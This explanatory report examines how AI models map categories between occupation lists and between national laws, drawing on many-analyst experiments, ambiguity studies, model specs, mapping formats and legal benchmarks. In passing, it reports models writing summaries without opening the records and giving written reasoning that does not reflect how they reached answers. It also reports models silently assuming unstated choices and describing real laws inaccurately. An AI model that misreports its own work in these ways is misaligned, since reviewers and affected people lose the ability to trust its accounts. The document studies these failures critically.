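For trading volume, nearly all the disagreement came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars typically found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. For market efficiency and dealers' earnings, no single choice explained much of the disagreement.

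Asking the agents to review one another's work left the spread almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply among agents that used the same kind of measure, but mostly because they copied those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A mapper who shows several models each other's crosswalks and waits for them to agree may also get agreement that comes mostly from copying.

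Models also differ in the choices they usually make. All the Claude Opus agents chose one method to measure market efficiency, and 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Running one model many times can therefore make a choice look settled when another company's model would choose differently.

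Gao and Xiao then used AI to test ten published studies. One agent listed the possible choices in each study and another judged which options were valid, before anyone had seen how the options affected the results. Eight of the ten conclusions held in at least some of the valid versions. In each of those eight studies, a single choice changed the share of versions that supported the conclusion by at least 15 percentage points.

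### Choices missing from the list

Changing choices one at a time can test only the choices someone has thought of. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, tested how much a list drawn up in advance leaves out. They took 204 AI analyses of the red-card data from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, plus 19 analyses of the same data by human teams, and used language models to extract every decision from the programs and reports. Other steps merged different descriptions of the same decision and grouped options that a single analyst couldn't sensibly use together.

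The result was 317 decisions with 777 options in total. Most of the decisions were rare. Only 17 were "pivotal", meaning they came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and the analysts were divided over them.

Bertran and colleagues sorted the AI analysts' choices using a fixed list of 21 types, but 33% of the 1,120 choices they extracted didn't fit any of them. Balaji and colleagues also compared their results with a shorter list of 11 decisions from the same research. They recovered at least 91% of that list, but 60% of the decisions analysts faced most often weren't on it.

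Reading the reports wouldn't have been enough to find all the choices, because about 7 to 9% of the decisions were "silent", meaning an analyst's program carried them out but the written report didn't mention them. That figure is uncertain, since using a different model to read the analyses roughly doubled it in one comparison.

The 17 pivotal decisions accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether an analyst found evidence of bias, when tested on analyses not used to build the prediction method. A wider set of 36 decisions accounted for only slightly more, 29%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The most influential decision was how to calculate the margin of error, which few readers would think to ask about.

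ForkSCOPE's grouping also varies: repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 decisions. But the common decisions were stable. Across two complete runs, every decision that came up in more than ten analyses in one run also appeared in the other. A mapper with limited time could start with those.

### What carries over to crosswalks

The experiments with AI analysts are relevant to crosswalks, although none involved one, because a crosswalk also results from a series of defensible choices. Models make those choices in much the same way, by writing programs and picking among options. The four models that mapped Denmark's occupation codes often gave different answers for the same pairs, so different models would probably produce different crosswalks too.

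In one test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the red-card experiment and let them fill in whatever it left open. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the method had covered the choices that mattered. A mapper could easily adapt this test by giving several models the same written equivalence criterion. The rows on which the models still disagreed would show where the criterion needs more detail.

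It is less clear whether a few choices would explain most of the differences between crosswalks. Each analyst in these experiments gave one overall estimate per question, while a crosswalk affects thousands of people through different rows. The choice between tasks and licences might decide most of the medical rows but hardly affect the computing ones. If so, the mapper would have to look for the important choices within each group of occupations.

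None of these studies tested whether a user's hopes influence a model's codes, either. An employer might mention that a visa depends on the answer, or ask for several possible codes and keep the best. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the second habit is riskier, since their analysts diverged as they searched. An agency could test for this influence by giving a model the same 500 job descriptions with and without a note that the employer hopes for a skilled occupation, then counting how many codes move to a higher skill level.

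Vernie and Grabmair's method is closer to a crosswalk, because their trees decide individual cases. But all the trees for a provision came from the same text. Two countries' rules would come from different texts, often with concepts that have no counterpart in the other, and the solver can't compare the parts of a tree that have no match.

### Noise, shared errors and defensible versions

Some flips are noise, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The mapper should therefore run each version several times before attributing a flip to a choice. Suppose a model matches a job to a skilled occupation in nine of ten runs under one criterion and two of ten under another. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the criterion probably matters. Counts of six and four would show only that the model's answers vary between runs. In a crosswalk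 with thousands of uncertain rows, a few large gaps will arise by chance, and rerunning the rows with large gaps would show which ones.

Comparing models can't reveal errors or choices that they all share. In the gym case, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 disagreed about one part of the law and made the same mistake about another, and only the disagreement appeared in the results. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the market data, while 58% of human teams in an earlier experiment on similar questions calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao's wording of the task may be part of the reason. To check a crosswalk for shared errors and choices, the mapper could ask people from both countries to map a sample of categories without seeing the models' answers.

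Somebody also has to decide which versions are defensible. A critic who includes careless alternatives can make any crosswalk look arbitrary, and an agency that allows only small variations can make its own look solid. Models can help with this decision but don't settle it. When a second company's model repeated Gao and Xiao's assessment of the ten studies, it reached the same overall verdict on six. Three of the four disagreements were about which statistical test should count. In the fourth, the second model never proposed one of the choices, which made the study's conclusion look more robust.

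Judging the options before seeing the results, as Gao and Xiao's agents did, makes it harder to choose options for their effects, but it still requires judgment. If the regulator in the licence example decides at the start that a nurse obviously must meet both conditions, the comparison leaves out rule B, and none of the 360 applicants appears on the list of flips.

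## What models tell the user about their choices

Comparing alternative crosswalks takes many runs, and somebody has to suspect a hidden choice before doing them. A model could save much of that work by telling the user which choices it had to make. It can ask a clarifying question before it starts, or state its assumption and carry on. In experiments on vague requests, models have usually done neither.

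### Answering without noticing the gap

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. They first looked at two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent to see what people leave out of their requests. In 176 cases, the researcher's final query contained information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as the place, period or population (45%), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison (33%).

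Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the shortened questions to three agents and scored the answers against the original questions. Removing all of this information at once cut average scores by 26 to 65%, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked only the citations could have missed the problem. One question was about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with an inhaled drug. Without the mention of surgery, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

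The next table shows how the agents responded when all three kinds of information were missing. The ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Didn't appear to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The researchers also removed each kind of information separately. With those tests included, the most common response in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and missing information was to carry on without noticing.

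Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve the answer. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated one lost more marks than agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, so those answers might have been poor anyway.

The scoring also doesn't account for the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. In one test, the researchers replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus". The agent explained which two kinds of organism it would cover, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that explanation could have supplied the species name in seconds.

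Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish what they can find out by searching from what only the user can tell them. A model making a crosswalk can look up whether a foreign nursing diploma includes a psychiatric placement, but only the user can say whether the goal is to count nurses or license them. Without knowing the goal, the model may keep searching and only add detail to the wrong comparison.

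### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Some models can recognise an ambiguous question and still answer it without comment. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was when the television series MasterChef Junior starts in 2018, which has different answers in the United States and Britain. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

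When the researchers simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. None of the ten models was newer than GPT-4.1, and current models may ask more often. Su and Cardie suspect that training is part of the cause, because it rewards answers that human raters find useful and may give little reward for pointing out that a question is unclear.

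The models asked even less often when they also received relevant passages from Wikipedia. This could be a problem for crosswalks. Giving a model the official list is one of the best protections against invented codes, but if the effect carries over, it would also make the model less likely to mention what it assumed. A mapper could counter this by first asking the model which parts of the request have more than one reasonable reading, though some of the replies would be false alarms.

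In the dialogues that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, people rarely asked about an ambiguous reference and preferred to act on a guess, while language models sometimes did ask. Guessing is often reasonable in a conversation, because either person can correct a misunderstanding later. But a nurse whose application fails because of a guess in a crosswalk wasn't part of the conversation and had no chance to correct the mistake.

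None of these experiments involved crosswalks, so they give only a rough idea of what a mapper should expect. An agency could run its own test by deleting the stated purpose from 50 mapping requests and counting how often the model asks for it, states an assumption or does neither.

### The values in a default

A model that doesn't prompt the user for a choice uses a default. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) compared the defaults of six models with the choices of 100 American crowdworkers. The researchers picked 30 everyday tasks that seemed likely to involve values such as privacy, diversity or care for the environment, but didn't mention those values in the instructions. Each model did each task 100 times.

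Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. The models differed from one another on 27 tasks.

One task was to divide students into study groups based on their test scores. People and GPT-4o often spread the strongest students across the groups, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. Neither arrangement is a mistake, but they benefit different students, and a teacher who received only the finished groups would not be reminded of the other option. Another task was to "standardize" dates, some written with the month first and some with the day first. Converting 03/04 to a single format requires deciding which country's convention the writer followed.

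A difference between models and people doesn't show that a model holds a value. A model may avoid the farmers' market because it treats the lowest price as the obvious aim of any purchase. The choices of American crowdworkers aren't a standard of correctness. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the study shows that an unstated default can favour some people over others, and that changing the model can change who benefits.

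### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what the user wants.

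In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI probably still wants this, since Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar in philosophy and practice. On contested values, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to act on their own view of what is good for society.

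Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it wants Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want and to give balanced information on contested political questions.

Suppose a hospital's personnel officer asks a model to map 40 foreign nursing diplomas to the hospital's job grades. Under either document, the model should first check whether the conversation shows what the crosswalk is for. If the officer has been discussing salaries, the model can reasonably assume that the grades will set pay, and say so. If nothing indicates the purpose, the model should ask, because the answer could change most of the links. If six syllabuses are missing and the model has inferred their content from the course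 titles, it should say that too. But if the hospital's rules don't specify whether a missing placement matters, the model should show the officer both results and let her choose.

The decision is harder when the user isn't the right person to make the value judgment. An employer preparing an H-1B registration might ask for the code of a job that fits two occupations equally well. If the model asks which criterion to use, the employer can choose the one that brings more lottery entries, which lowers the other applicants' chances. Faithfulness to the user's intent is a reason to offer that choice, but concern for the other applicants is a reason not to. The model could defensibly give both codes, quote the official definitions and explain which duties would decide between them, without mentioning the lottery. But an employer could fairly object that the model had withheld relevant information.

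Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A published aim also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests for this. A user who needs to know what a model assumed should still use the original request to ask for a list of assumptions.

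### A complete mapping record

An assumption stated in a chat is easily lost when somebody copies the finished table into another program. A mapping record stays with the link and lists who the mapper was, what they decided, the criterion they used, and which versions of the classification systems they worked from.

The record below continues the invented example of an accountant who could fit any of four categories, depending on the criterion. In this record, a regulator is deciding which foreign accountants may apply for jobs reserved for certified accountants.

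| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | "Accountant", national occupation list, 2024 edition |
| Target | 40 "Certified accountant", target list, 2025 edition |
| Relation | Overlapping: both need a licence, but the first mostly keep books and the second mostly audit |
| Purpose | Deciding who may apply for jobs reserved for category 40 |
| Criterion | The legal right to sign a company's accounts, ignoring tasks, education and pay |
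| Rejected alternatives | 10 "Bookkeeper" (closest on tasks), 20 "Payroll and tax assistant" (closest on pay), 30 "Financial analyst" (closest on education) |
| Confidence | 0.85 that the foreign licence gives this right |
| Cut-off | 0.80, because the regulator's board considers a wrong acceptance four times as bad as a wrong refusal |
| Who could lose | Companies, if the licence turns out to be weaker than it looks |
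| Author | Language model, with its version and the exact instructions, 12 October 2026 |
| Reviewer | A licensing officer who read both countries' licensing laws, 20 October 2026 |
| Unsuitable uses | Labour statistics and pay scales |

The entries for relation, confidence and versions are mostly factual, and a reviewer can check them against the two lists and the two laws. The criterion and the cut-off are value judgments, and recording them lets an accountant who disagrees with the result object to the specific entry she thinks is wrong. She might accept that the foreign licence is 85% likely to be equivalent but think the board exaggerates the harm of a wrong acceptance.

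### What the standard formats leave out

Mappers can use an existing file format for these records. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a table with one row per link and agreed column names. The comparison table shows how it differs from the 2023 release of HL7's ConceptMap, which is part of the health-record standard FHIR.

| Information | SSSOM | FHIR ConceptMap |
|---|---|---|
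| Relation | A field for each link | A field for each link |
| Versions of both systems | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 for each link | No standard field, though users can add one |
| Author and reviewer | Can differ for each link | Named for the whole map |
| Purpose | Only in a general description | A text field for the whole map |
| Equivalence criterion | Can go in a field for the rule the mapper followed | Only in comments or the statement of purpose |
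| Rejected alternatives | Can record that two categories don't match | Can record that two categories aren't related |
| Which error is worse, and who decided | No field | No field |

Both formats can record that a link is false, but neither has a field for a rejected link that would be right for another purpose. The regulator rejected the link between "accountant" and "financial analyst" because education wasn't what mattered for signing accounts. Marking the two as a non-match would be misleading, because they do match on education.

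SSSOM's confidence field can also mislead if the mapping doesn't state the criterion for a match. A confidence of 0.9 that two occupations match might refer to their tasks or to their licences. A mapper can state the criterion in a comment, which people can read but software can't easily search or compare.

People don't always fill in the field for the relation between two categories usefully. *ISCO08 to USA SOC 2010 Crosswalk* (2024), a ConceptMap published by IHE, an organisation that promotes shared standards for health data, links American occupation codes to international ones. In its entries for soldiers, managers, doctors and teachers, every link has the relation "is subsumed by", meaning that the international category covers all of the American one. One of these links puts "chief executives" under "traditional chiefs and heads of villages", which, taken literally, means that all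 American chief executives are traditional chiefs or village heads.

Other rows put the same chief executives under "senior government officials" and "managing directors and chief executives". The American category overlaps with all three, so the relation is wrong even if each link is useful as a suggestion. The title also describes a crosswalk from the international list to the American one, but the rows run the other way. Software that checked only whether each link had a relation would report no errors.

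Records that a model writes also need checking. Ye, Huang and colleagues, whose work on an interface for hidden decisions is discussed later in this section, cite research finding that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found a simpler problem. They told ten models, mostly small or older ones, to write a short summary of the files of simulated public services. The models produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only half. A model could similarly write that it had compared two licensing laws without opening either.

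Ordinary software can fill in much of a mapping record more reliably than a language model. It can log the versions of both lists, the candidates the search returned, the model's instructions and the files it opened. The reviewer can then compare the model's explanation with that log. The organisation that will use the crosswalk should supply the purpose and the cut-off.

### Which notes anybody will read

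A crosswalk with 2,000 links would have 2,000 mapping records, which would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes each. The few that determined whether someone could hold a licence would look much like the rest. A model therefore needs some way to direct the user's attention.

Asking first works well for choices that affect the whole table. Suppose a question about the table's purpose takes the user a minute to answer, and a wrong guess means repeating two hours of work. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is more than 1 in 120. Asking about every row is harder to justify, since 2,000 one-minute questions would take more than 33 hours. The model can't ask first when a program runs it overnight and nobody is there to reply.

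Stating one assumption takes almost no time and works without a user present, but the user has to know why the assumption matters. "I matched occupations by their tasks" will mean little to an official who doesn't realise that matching by licence would give a different result. "Matching by licence instead would change 31 links, which are listed below" is far more useful, but the model has to build both versions first.

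The third option is to flag only the links that change an outcome, which the mapper can find by comparing alternative crosswalks. If 50 of the 2,000 links decide whether somebody qualifies for a visa, a user can read the records for those 50 in less than two hours. But the mapper has to know the table's purpose to choose which links to flag, so it still has to ask the user or state an assumption. The flags also become unreliable when the purpose changes, because a link that makes no difference to a visa may decide whether somebody gets a pension. An official who reuses the table for pensions could wrongly assume that the unflagged links don't matter.

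These methods work best together. The model can ask about the purpose and criterion once, state its assumptions about smaller matters, and flag the links that change a result for that purpose. It should also save the unflagged records. Hardly anyone will read them at first, but someone who reuses the table can search them and produce new flags, and someone appealing a decision needs only the record behind it.

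### The conceptual multiverse

A list of flags shows which links depend on a choice, but the user may also want to try the other options. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets users do this with open-ended questions. The idea comes from multiverse analysis, a statistical method that works much like comparing alternative crosswalks. The user sees a question such as "Should we fear death?" followed by a series of decisions, each with several options. One early decision is whether the answer depends on what death takes away from a person. The user can choose an option and see which answers follow, or start from an answer and trace the decisions behind it.

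Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates the decisions, checks them and repairs those that fail. One check is for missing reasonable options. Another is whether an option's wording describes every effect of choosing it. In a crosswalk, an option labelled "match on tasks" would fail the second check if choosing it also dropped every occupation without a task description.

Fifteen students tried the interface, five each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The philosophy students wrote a short essay after using ChatGPT, then revised it after exploring the multiverse. One reversed their answer, three changed their argument or conclusion in other ways, and one only added open questions at the end. Because everyone used the multiverse second, some of the changes may have come from having more time to think. Some participants disliked having so many options. One philosophy student called the multiverse "overwhelming",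 and another worried about "losing the plot".

The alignment students judged how an AI assistant should answer a difficult request. One of them noticed that a single flawed assumption near the top of the tree had spoiled all the answers below it, and asked whether they could mark them all as bad at once. This would be especially useful for crosswalks, where one choice of criterion can determine thousands of links. A reviewer who thought pay was the wrong basis for matching nurses could reject that option once, instead of rejecting every link that depended on it.

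The multiverses for philosophy contained an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers, and those for alignment averaged 173 decisions and 394 answers. An official with a queue of applicants has no time to explore a multiverse of that size, but a committee designing a crosswalk might. Ye and colleagues spent a long time working with one expert in each field to teach the system which questions and options were reasonable. A crosswalk between two countries would need experts from both, and they might disagree about which options to include.

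## Working across jurisdictions with different rules

Experts from two countries are especially likely to disagree about legal categories, because lawmakers define these categories partly by their consequences. Being a "worker" in British law, for example, largely means having the rights that British law gives to workers, such as the minimum wage, whereas a stroke is the same condition whatever code a hospital gives it.

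A legal category links a list of conditions to a list of consequences. Suppose people in one country become spouses through a wedding or after ten years of living together, and spouses can inherit from each other. In a second country, only a wedding makes people spouses, but spouses also owe each other maintenance after they separate. If "spouse" is translated by its dictionary equivalent, a man from the first country who became a spouse by living with his partner could be held to owe maintenance, even though neither country's law requires him to pay it.

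How a legal claim is classified can determine which country's law applies. Each country has rules, known as private international law, for choosing the law that governs a dispute with foreign connections. For example, these rules may select one country's law if the claim concerns a contract and another's if it concerns an inheritance. A court therefore has to classify a claim before it can choose a law, a step that lawyers call characterisation. If the countries involved would classify the claim differently, the court has to decide whose categories to use.

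### A Maltese widow in Algeria

Allarousse (1991), in *A Comparative Approach to the Conflict of Characterization in Private International Law*, describes a famous case that an appeal court in Algiers decided in 1889. A couple married and lived in Malta, then moved to French-ruled Algeria. The husband acquired land there and later died. Maltese law gave his widow half of the couple's common property, plus a quarter of what her husband left, the "poor spouse's quarter".

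Under French private international law, Maltese law governed the couple's matrimonial property because they had made their first home in Malta. But French law governed the inheritance of land in Algeria, and at that time it gave a surviving wife no rights as an heir. The widow could claim her half of the common property either way, but she could also get the quarter only if it was classified as matrimonial property rather than inheritance.

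If the land was worth 80,000 francs and was all common property, the widow's half was 40,000 francs. Her husband left the other 40,000, and who got a quarter of that, 10,000 francs, depended on how the quarter was classified. The court looked at how the Maltese code classified it, called it matrimonial property and ruled for the widow. Unless the law had already settled the classification, the court was making a value judgment.

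### Whose categories to use

The French jurist Bartin argued that a court should classify claims by its own country's concepts. The court is interpreting its own country's rule, and it can't consult the law that governs the claim until it has worked out which law that is. But this approach can distort foreign rules.

In *Ogden v Ogden*, a 19-year-old Frenchman married an Englishwoman in England without the parental consent that French law required. A French court annulled the marriage, and the woman then married an Englishman. An English court later treated parental consent as a formality, as English law did, and held the first marriage valid because the ceremony had met English requirements. *A Survey of the Characterization Problem in the Conflict of Laws* (1939) points out that in England she was still married to a man who, under French law, was someone else's husband.

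Another French jurist, Despagnet, wanted courts to use the categories of the foreign law that governs the claim. He thought a court wasn't really applying foreign law if it reclassified that law's rules. His approach helps with institutions the court's own law lacks, such as English trusts in France. But it is circular when the classification determines which foreign law applies.

Respecting every country's labels can also produce a result that no country wants. Allarousse describes a German case about an unpaid promissory note from Tennessee. The time limit for suing had passed under both German and Tennessee law. German law classified time limits as part of the debt, and Tennessee law governed the debt. Tennessee law classified them as court procedure, and German law governed procedure in the German court. The court accepted both labels, concluded that neither time limit applied and let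 the creditor sue. In a later case, it applied the foreign time limit despite its label. A model could make the same mistake with a crosswalk in which every label is correct.

A third group, including the jurists Rabel and Beckett, wanted courts to compare what rules do in many legal systems and base general categories on the comparison. This would avoid favouring one country's concepts. But comparison may show only that some countries treat parental consent as a formality and others as a condition for being able to marry. It doesn't show which category a court should choose.

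Allarousse finds that most courts use their own categories but interpret them flexibly. The French scholar Batiffol proposed that a court first study what the foreign rule does within its own legal system, then decide where the rule belongs among the court's categories. A mapper could likewise ask a model to describe the foreign rule before naming a local category. A reviewer could then see whether the model had described the rule incorrectly or only made a debatable choice of category.

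### Matching offences by name, elements or conduct

Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, a requirement called double criminality. To check this, officials can compare the names of the offences, their elements (what a prosecutor must prove) or the person's conduct.

Names are the least reliable basis for matching categories across jurisdictions. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese legal term *tokkyo*, which means "patent", while its written counterpart in Chinese, *tèxǔ*, means "special authorization". Even countries that share a language can define "burglary" differently.

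In an invented example, one country asks another to extradite a suspect. The requesting country defines "burglary" as breaking into any building, while the country holding the suspect limits it to breaking into a home.

| Compare by | Suspect broke into a home | Suspect broke into a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Match | Match |
| Elements | No match, because the foreign offence is broader | No match, for the same reason |
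| Conduct | Match | No match |

In *Norris v Government of the United States* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, chose between comparing the elements of offences and comparing the alleged conduct. American prosecutors wanted to try Ian Norris, a retired British executive, for fixing the prices of carbon products and for obstructing the investigation. By 2008, Britain had a "cartel offence" that covered price-fixing, but matching the offences by name would have missed two problems. Parliament had created the British offence only after the alleged price-fixing ended, and it required dishonesty, which the American offence didn't.

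The Lords compared conduct, asking whether the alleged acts would have been a crime if Norris had done them in Britain at the time. Secret price-fixing wasn't a crime then unless it involved something more, such as deception or intimidation, so it couldn't justify extradition. Obstructing an investigation was a crime, and Britain extradited Norris on the obstruction charges in 2010.

Comparing the elements of offences lets some suspects avoid trial because the two countries drafted their laws differently. Comparing conduct avoids this, but it exposes more people to trial abroad and relies on the requesting country's account of what the suspect did. If the treaty or statute doesn't specify which comparison to use, choosing between them is a value judgment.

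A crosswalk can record that two offences have the same elements, but comparing conduct requires the facts of each case. New York's highest court combined the two methods in a 2007 case about when people convicted elsewhere must join the state's sex offender register. Officials compare the elements first. If the other jurisdiction's offence is broader than New York's, they look at what the person did. An AI system could work the same way, using a crosswalk for offences that match fully and sending the rest to someone who can read the case file.

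### Matching legal results to countries

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep the laws of China, California and Germany apart. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, with seven sets of facts for each. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

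The benchmark has 6,149 questions of three types. In the first, the model must give the result in one named jurisdiction. In the second, it must choose the correct combination of results for all three jurisdictions. In the third and hardest, it must assign each jurisdiction a result from a pool of possible results. The score in the last column below combines correct assignments with the quality of the legal citations, and is zero for a question if any assignment is wrong.

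| Model | One jurisdiction | Correct combination | Assign all three results | Assignments and citations (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 8.0 |

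Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right legal results but often attach them to the wrong jurisdiction. That would be a serious fault in a crosswalk, because a German parent given the Californian answer might think that only the teenager could undo the purchase.

GPT-5.6 tended to get whole questions right or wrong, so some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the answer format as well as confusion about the law. It assigned the right result to each jurisdiction about half the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all three jurisdictions right in about 11% of cases, but it did so in 43.7%.

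How Yang and colleagues selected the questions adds to this doubt. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on the answer and cited the right sources, and then had lawyers review it. It would be odd if the next versions of two of those models had become so much worse at the same law. The selection also removed questions that divided the three models, so the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks probably overstate how well models handle disputed law. Models can disagree even about a single text, as they did over Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

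Llama's errors look more like confusion between countries. It assigned the right result to California 78% of the time, to Germany 66% and to China 42%. The benchmark's wrong answers are modeled on typical confusions, such as swapping two countries' rules or applying a familiar doctrine everywhere. The scores don't show which of these misled the models most often.

Giving the model search results from a collection of laws improved its answers in some settings but barely raised the scores that also count citations. The model still had to connect each law to the right conclusion. Training smaller models on CrossLex questions helped much more.

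### Real laws with the wrong contents

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured whether models describe some places' laws more accurately than others'. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic, and removed details that revealed the location. They asked three models from late 2024 to answer each problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, naming a relevant law and summarising it. Each model answered ten times, and lawyers checked the most common answer against the law.

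| Place | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Some errors were minor, such as citing a neighbouring subsection. Only 0.5% of all answers cited a law that didn't exist. Far more often, a model named a real law but gave a section that didn't exist or misdescribed what the law says. Asked about a defendant who flees before a court date in Sydney, one model cited a real section and summarised it as a power to issue arrest warrants. That section actually covers offenders who claim that an authority revoked their parole because of false information. Software that checks only whether a law exists would miss this error, just as it would miss a real diagnosis code that doesn't fit the patient.

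Curran and colleagues suggest that the models may know less about laws that fewer people write about, but they didn't test this. The models' answers contained errors in 39% of the cases where they cited Australia's national employment law, but in all 32 cases where they cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. All three places use English, so the study doesn't show how models handle smaller languages.

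Answers that a model repeated word for word in more of its ten attempts were much less likely to contain errors. An agency could have a lawyer review answers that change between attempts, but this would miss any mistake the model repeated every time.

In *Bridging National and International Legal Data*, Nakamura (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy when programs match legal provisions by meaning. The F1 score was 0.77 between Japan's electricity and gas laws, but 0.35 between Japanese and German family law. In a later prototype, Nakamura links Japanese provisions to Korean ones only if their similarity is at least 0.95, but to French ones if it is at least 0.80. The different thresholds keep the number of links comparable, which makes the prototype's chart easier to study. However, someone who saw only the links could wrongly conclude that Japanese law is about as close to French law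 as to Korean law.

### Why comparing functions is also a choice

CrossLex and the study of three cities both align laws by function. They start with a practical problem, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, and compare how each place resolves it. This is a sensible way to compare places whose laws use different words and structures, but it requires someone to choose the problems.

Yang and colleagues included only issues that made sense in all three jurisdictions, which leaves out many categories with no counterpart. Curran and colleagues used problems posted on one English-language forum. Problems from Chinese tenants or Maltese widows might have produced different questions and scores.

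A rule can also have several functions. The poor spouse's quarter could support a widow or reward her contribution to the marriage. Schmidt explains that some legal systems protect surviving spouses through inheritance law alone, while others also use matrimonial property law. The second group would look less generous than it is if we compared only inheritance rules. Comparing everything a widow receives would be fairer to those systems, but a court couldn't use that comparison to decide which category her claim belongs in.

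### One widow's share in Germany and Sweden

A recent case raised much the same question as the Maltese one. When a German spouse dies without a will and leaves children, the law normally gives the survivor a quarter of the estate. Under the standard German marriage regime, the survivor gets another quarter to settle what the couple gained financially during the marriage.

WTLR's *Mahnkopf v Mahnkopf* (2018) describes how this affected a widow whose husband left property in Germany and a half share of a property in Sweden. A German court certified that she and her son each inherited half. She then applied for a European Certificate of Succession, which proves an heir's rights in other EU countries. The certificate covers inheritance, so it mattered whether the extra quarter in her half was inheritance or matrimonial property. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated it as matrimonial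 property.

According to von Hein (2018), the EU's Court of Justice settled a question that had troubled German courts and academics for decades. It classified the extra quarter as inheritance, mainly because the rule divides a dead person's estate. This reasoning comes close to the comparison of functions that Rabel wanted. The approach works within the EU because one court can impose the same category on every country that the regulation binds.

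Suppose an AI system had to tell a Swedish official what share of the Swedish property belonged to Mrs Mahnkopf, and her husband's part of it was worth €200,000. If the system translated "surviving spouse" and applied Swedish inheritance law, it could give her the whole €200,000 at first, because a Swedish spouse normally inherits before the couple's shared children. German law gives her €100,000, which includes an extra quarter of her husband's part. If the system left out that quarter, she would get €50,000.

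A developer has several ways to reduce the risk of such mistakes:

- **Keep the original category.** The record could show "extra quarter under section 1371 of the German Civil Code" next to "inheritance". The Swedish official could then see where the second quarter came from. But the official would still need to know which label to act on.
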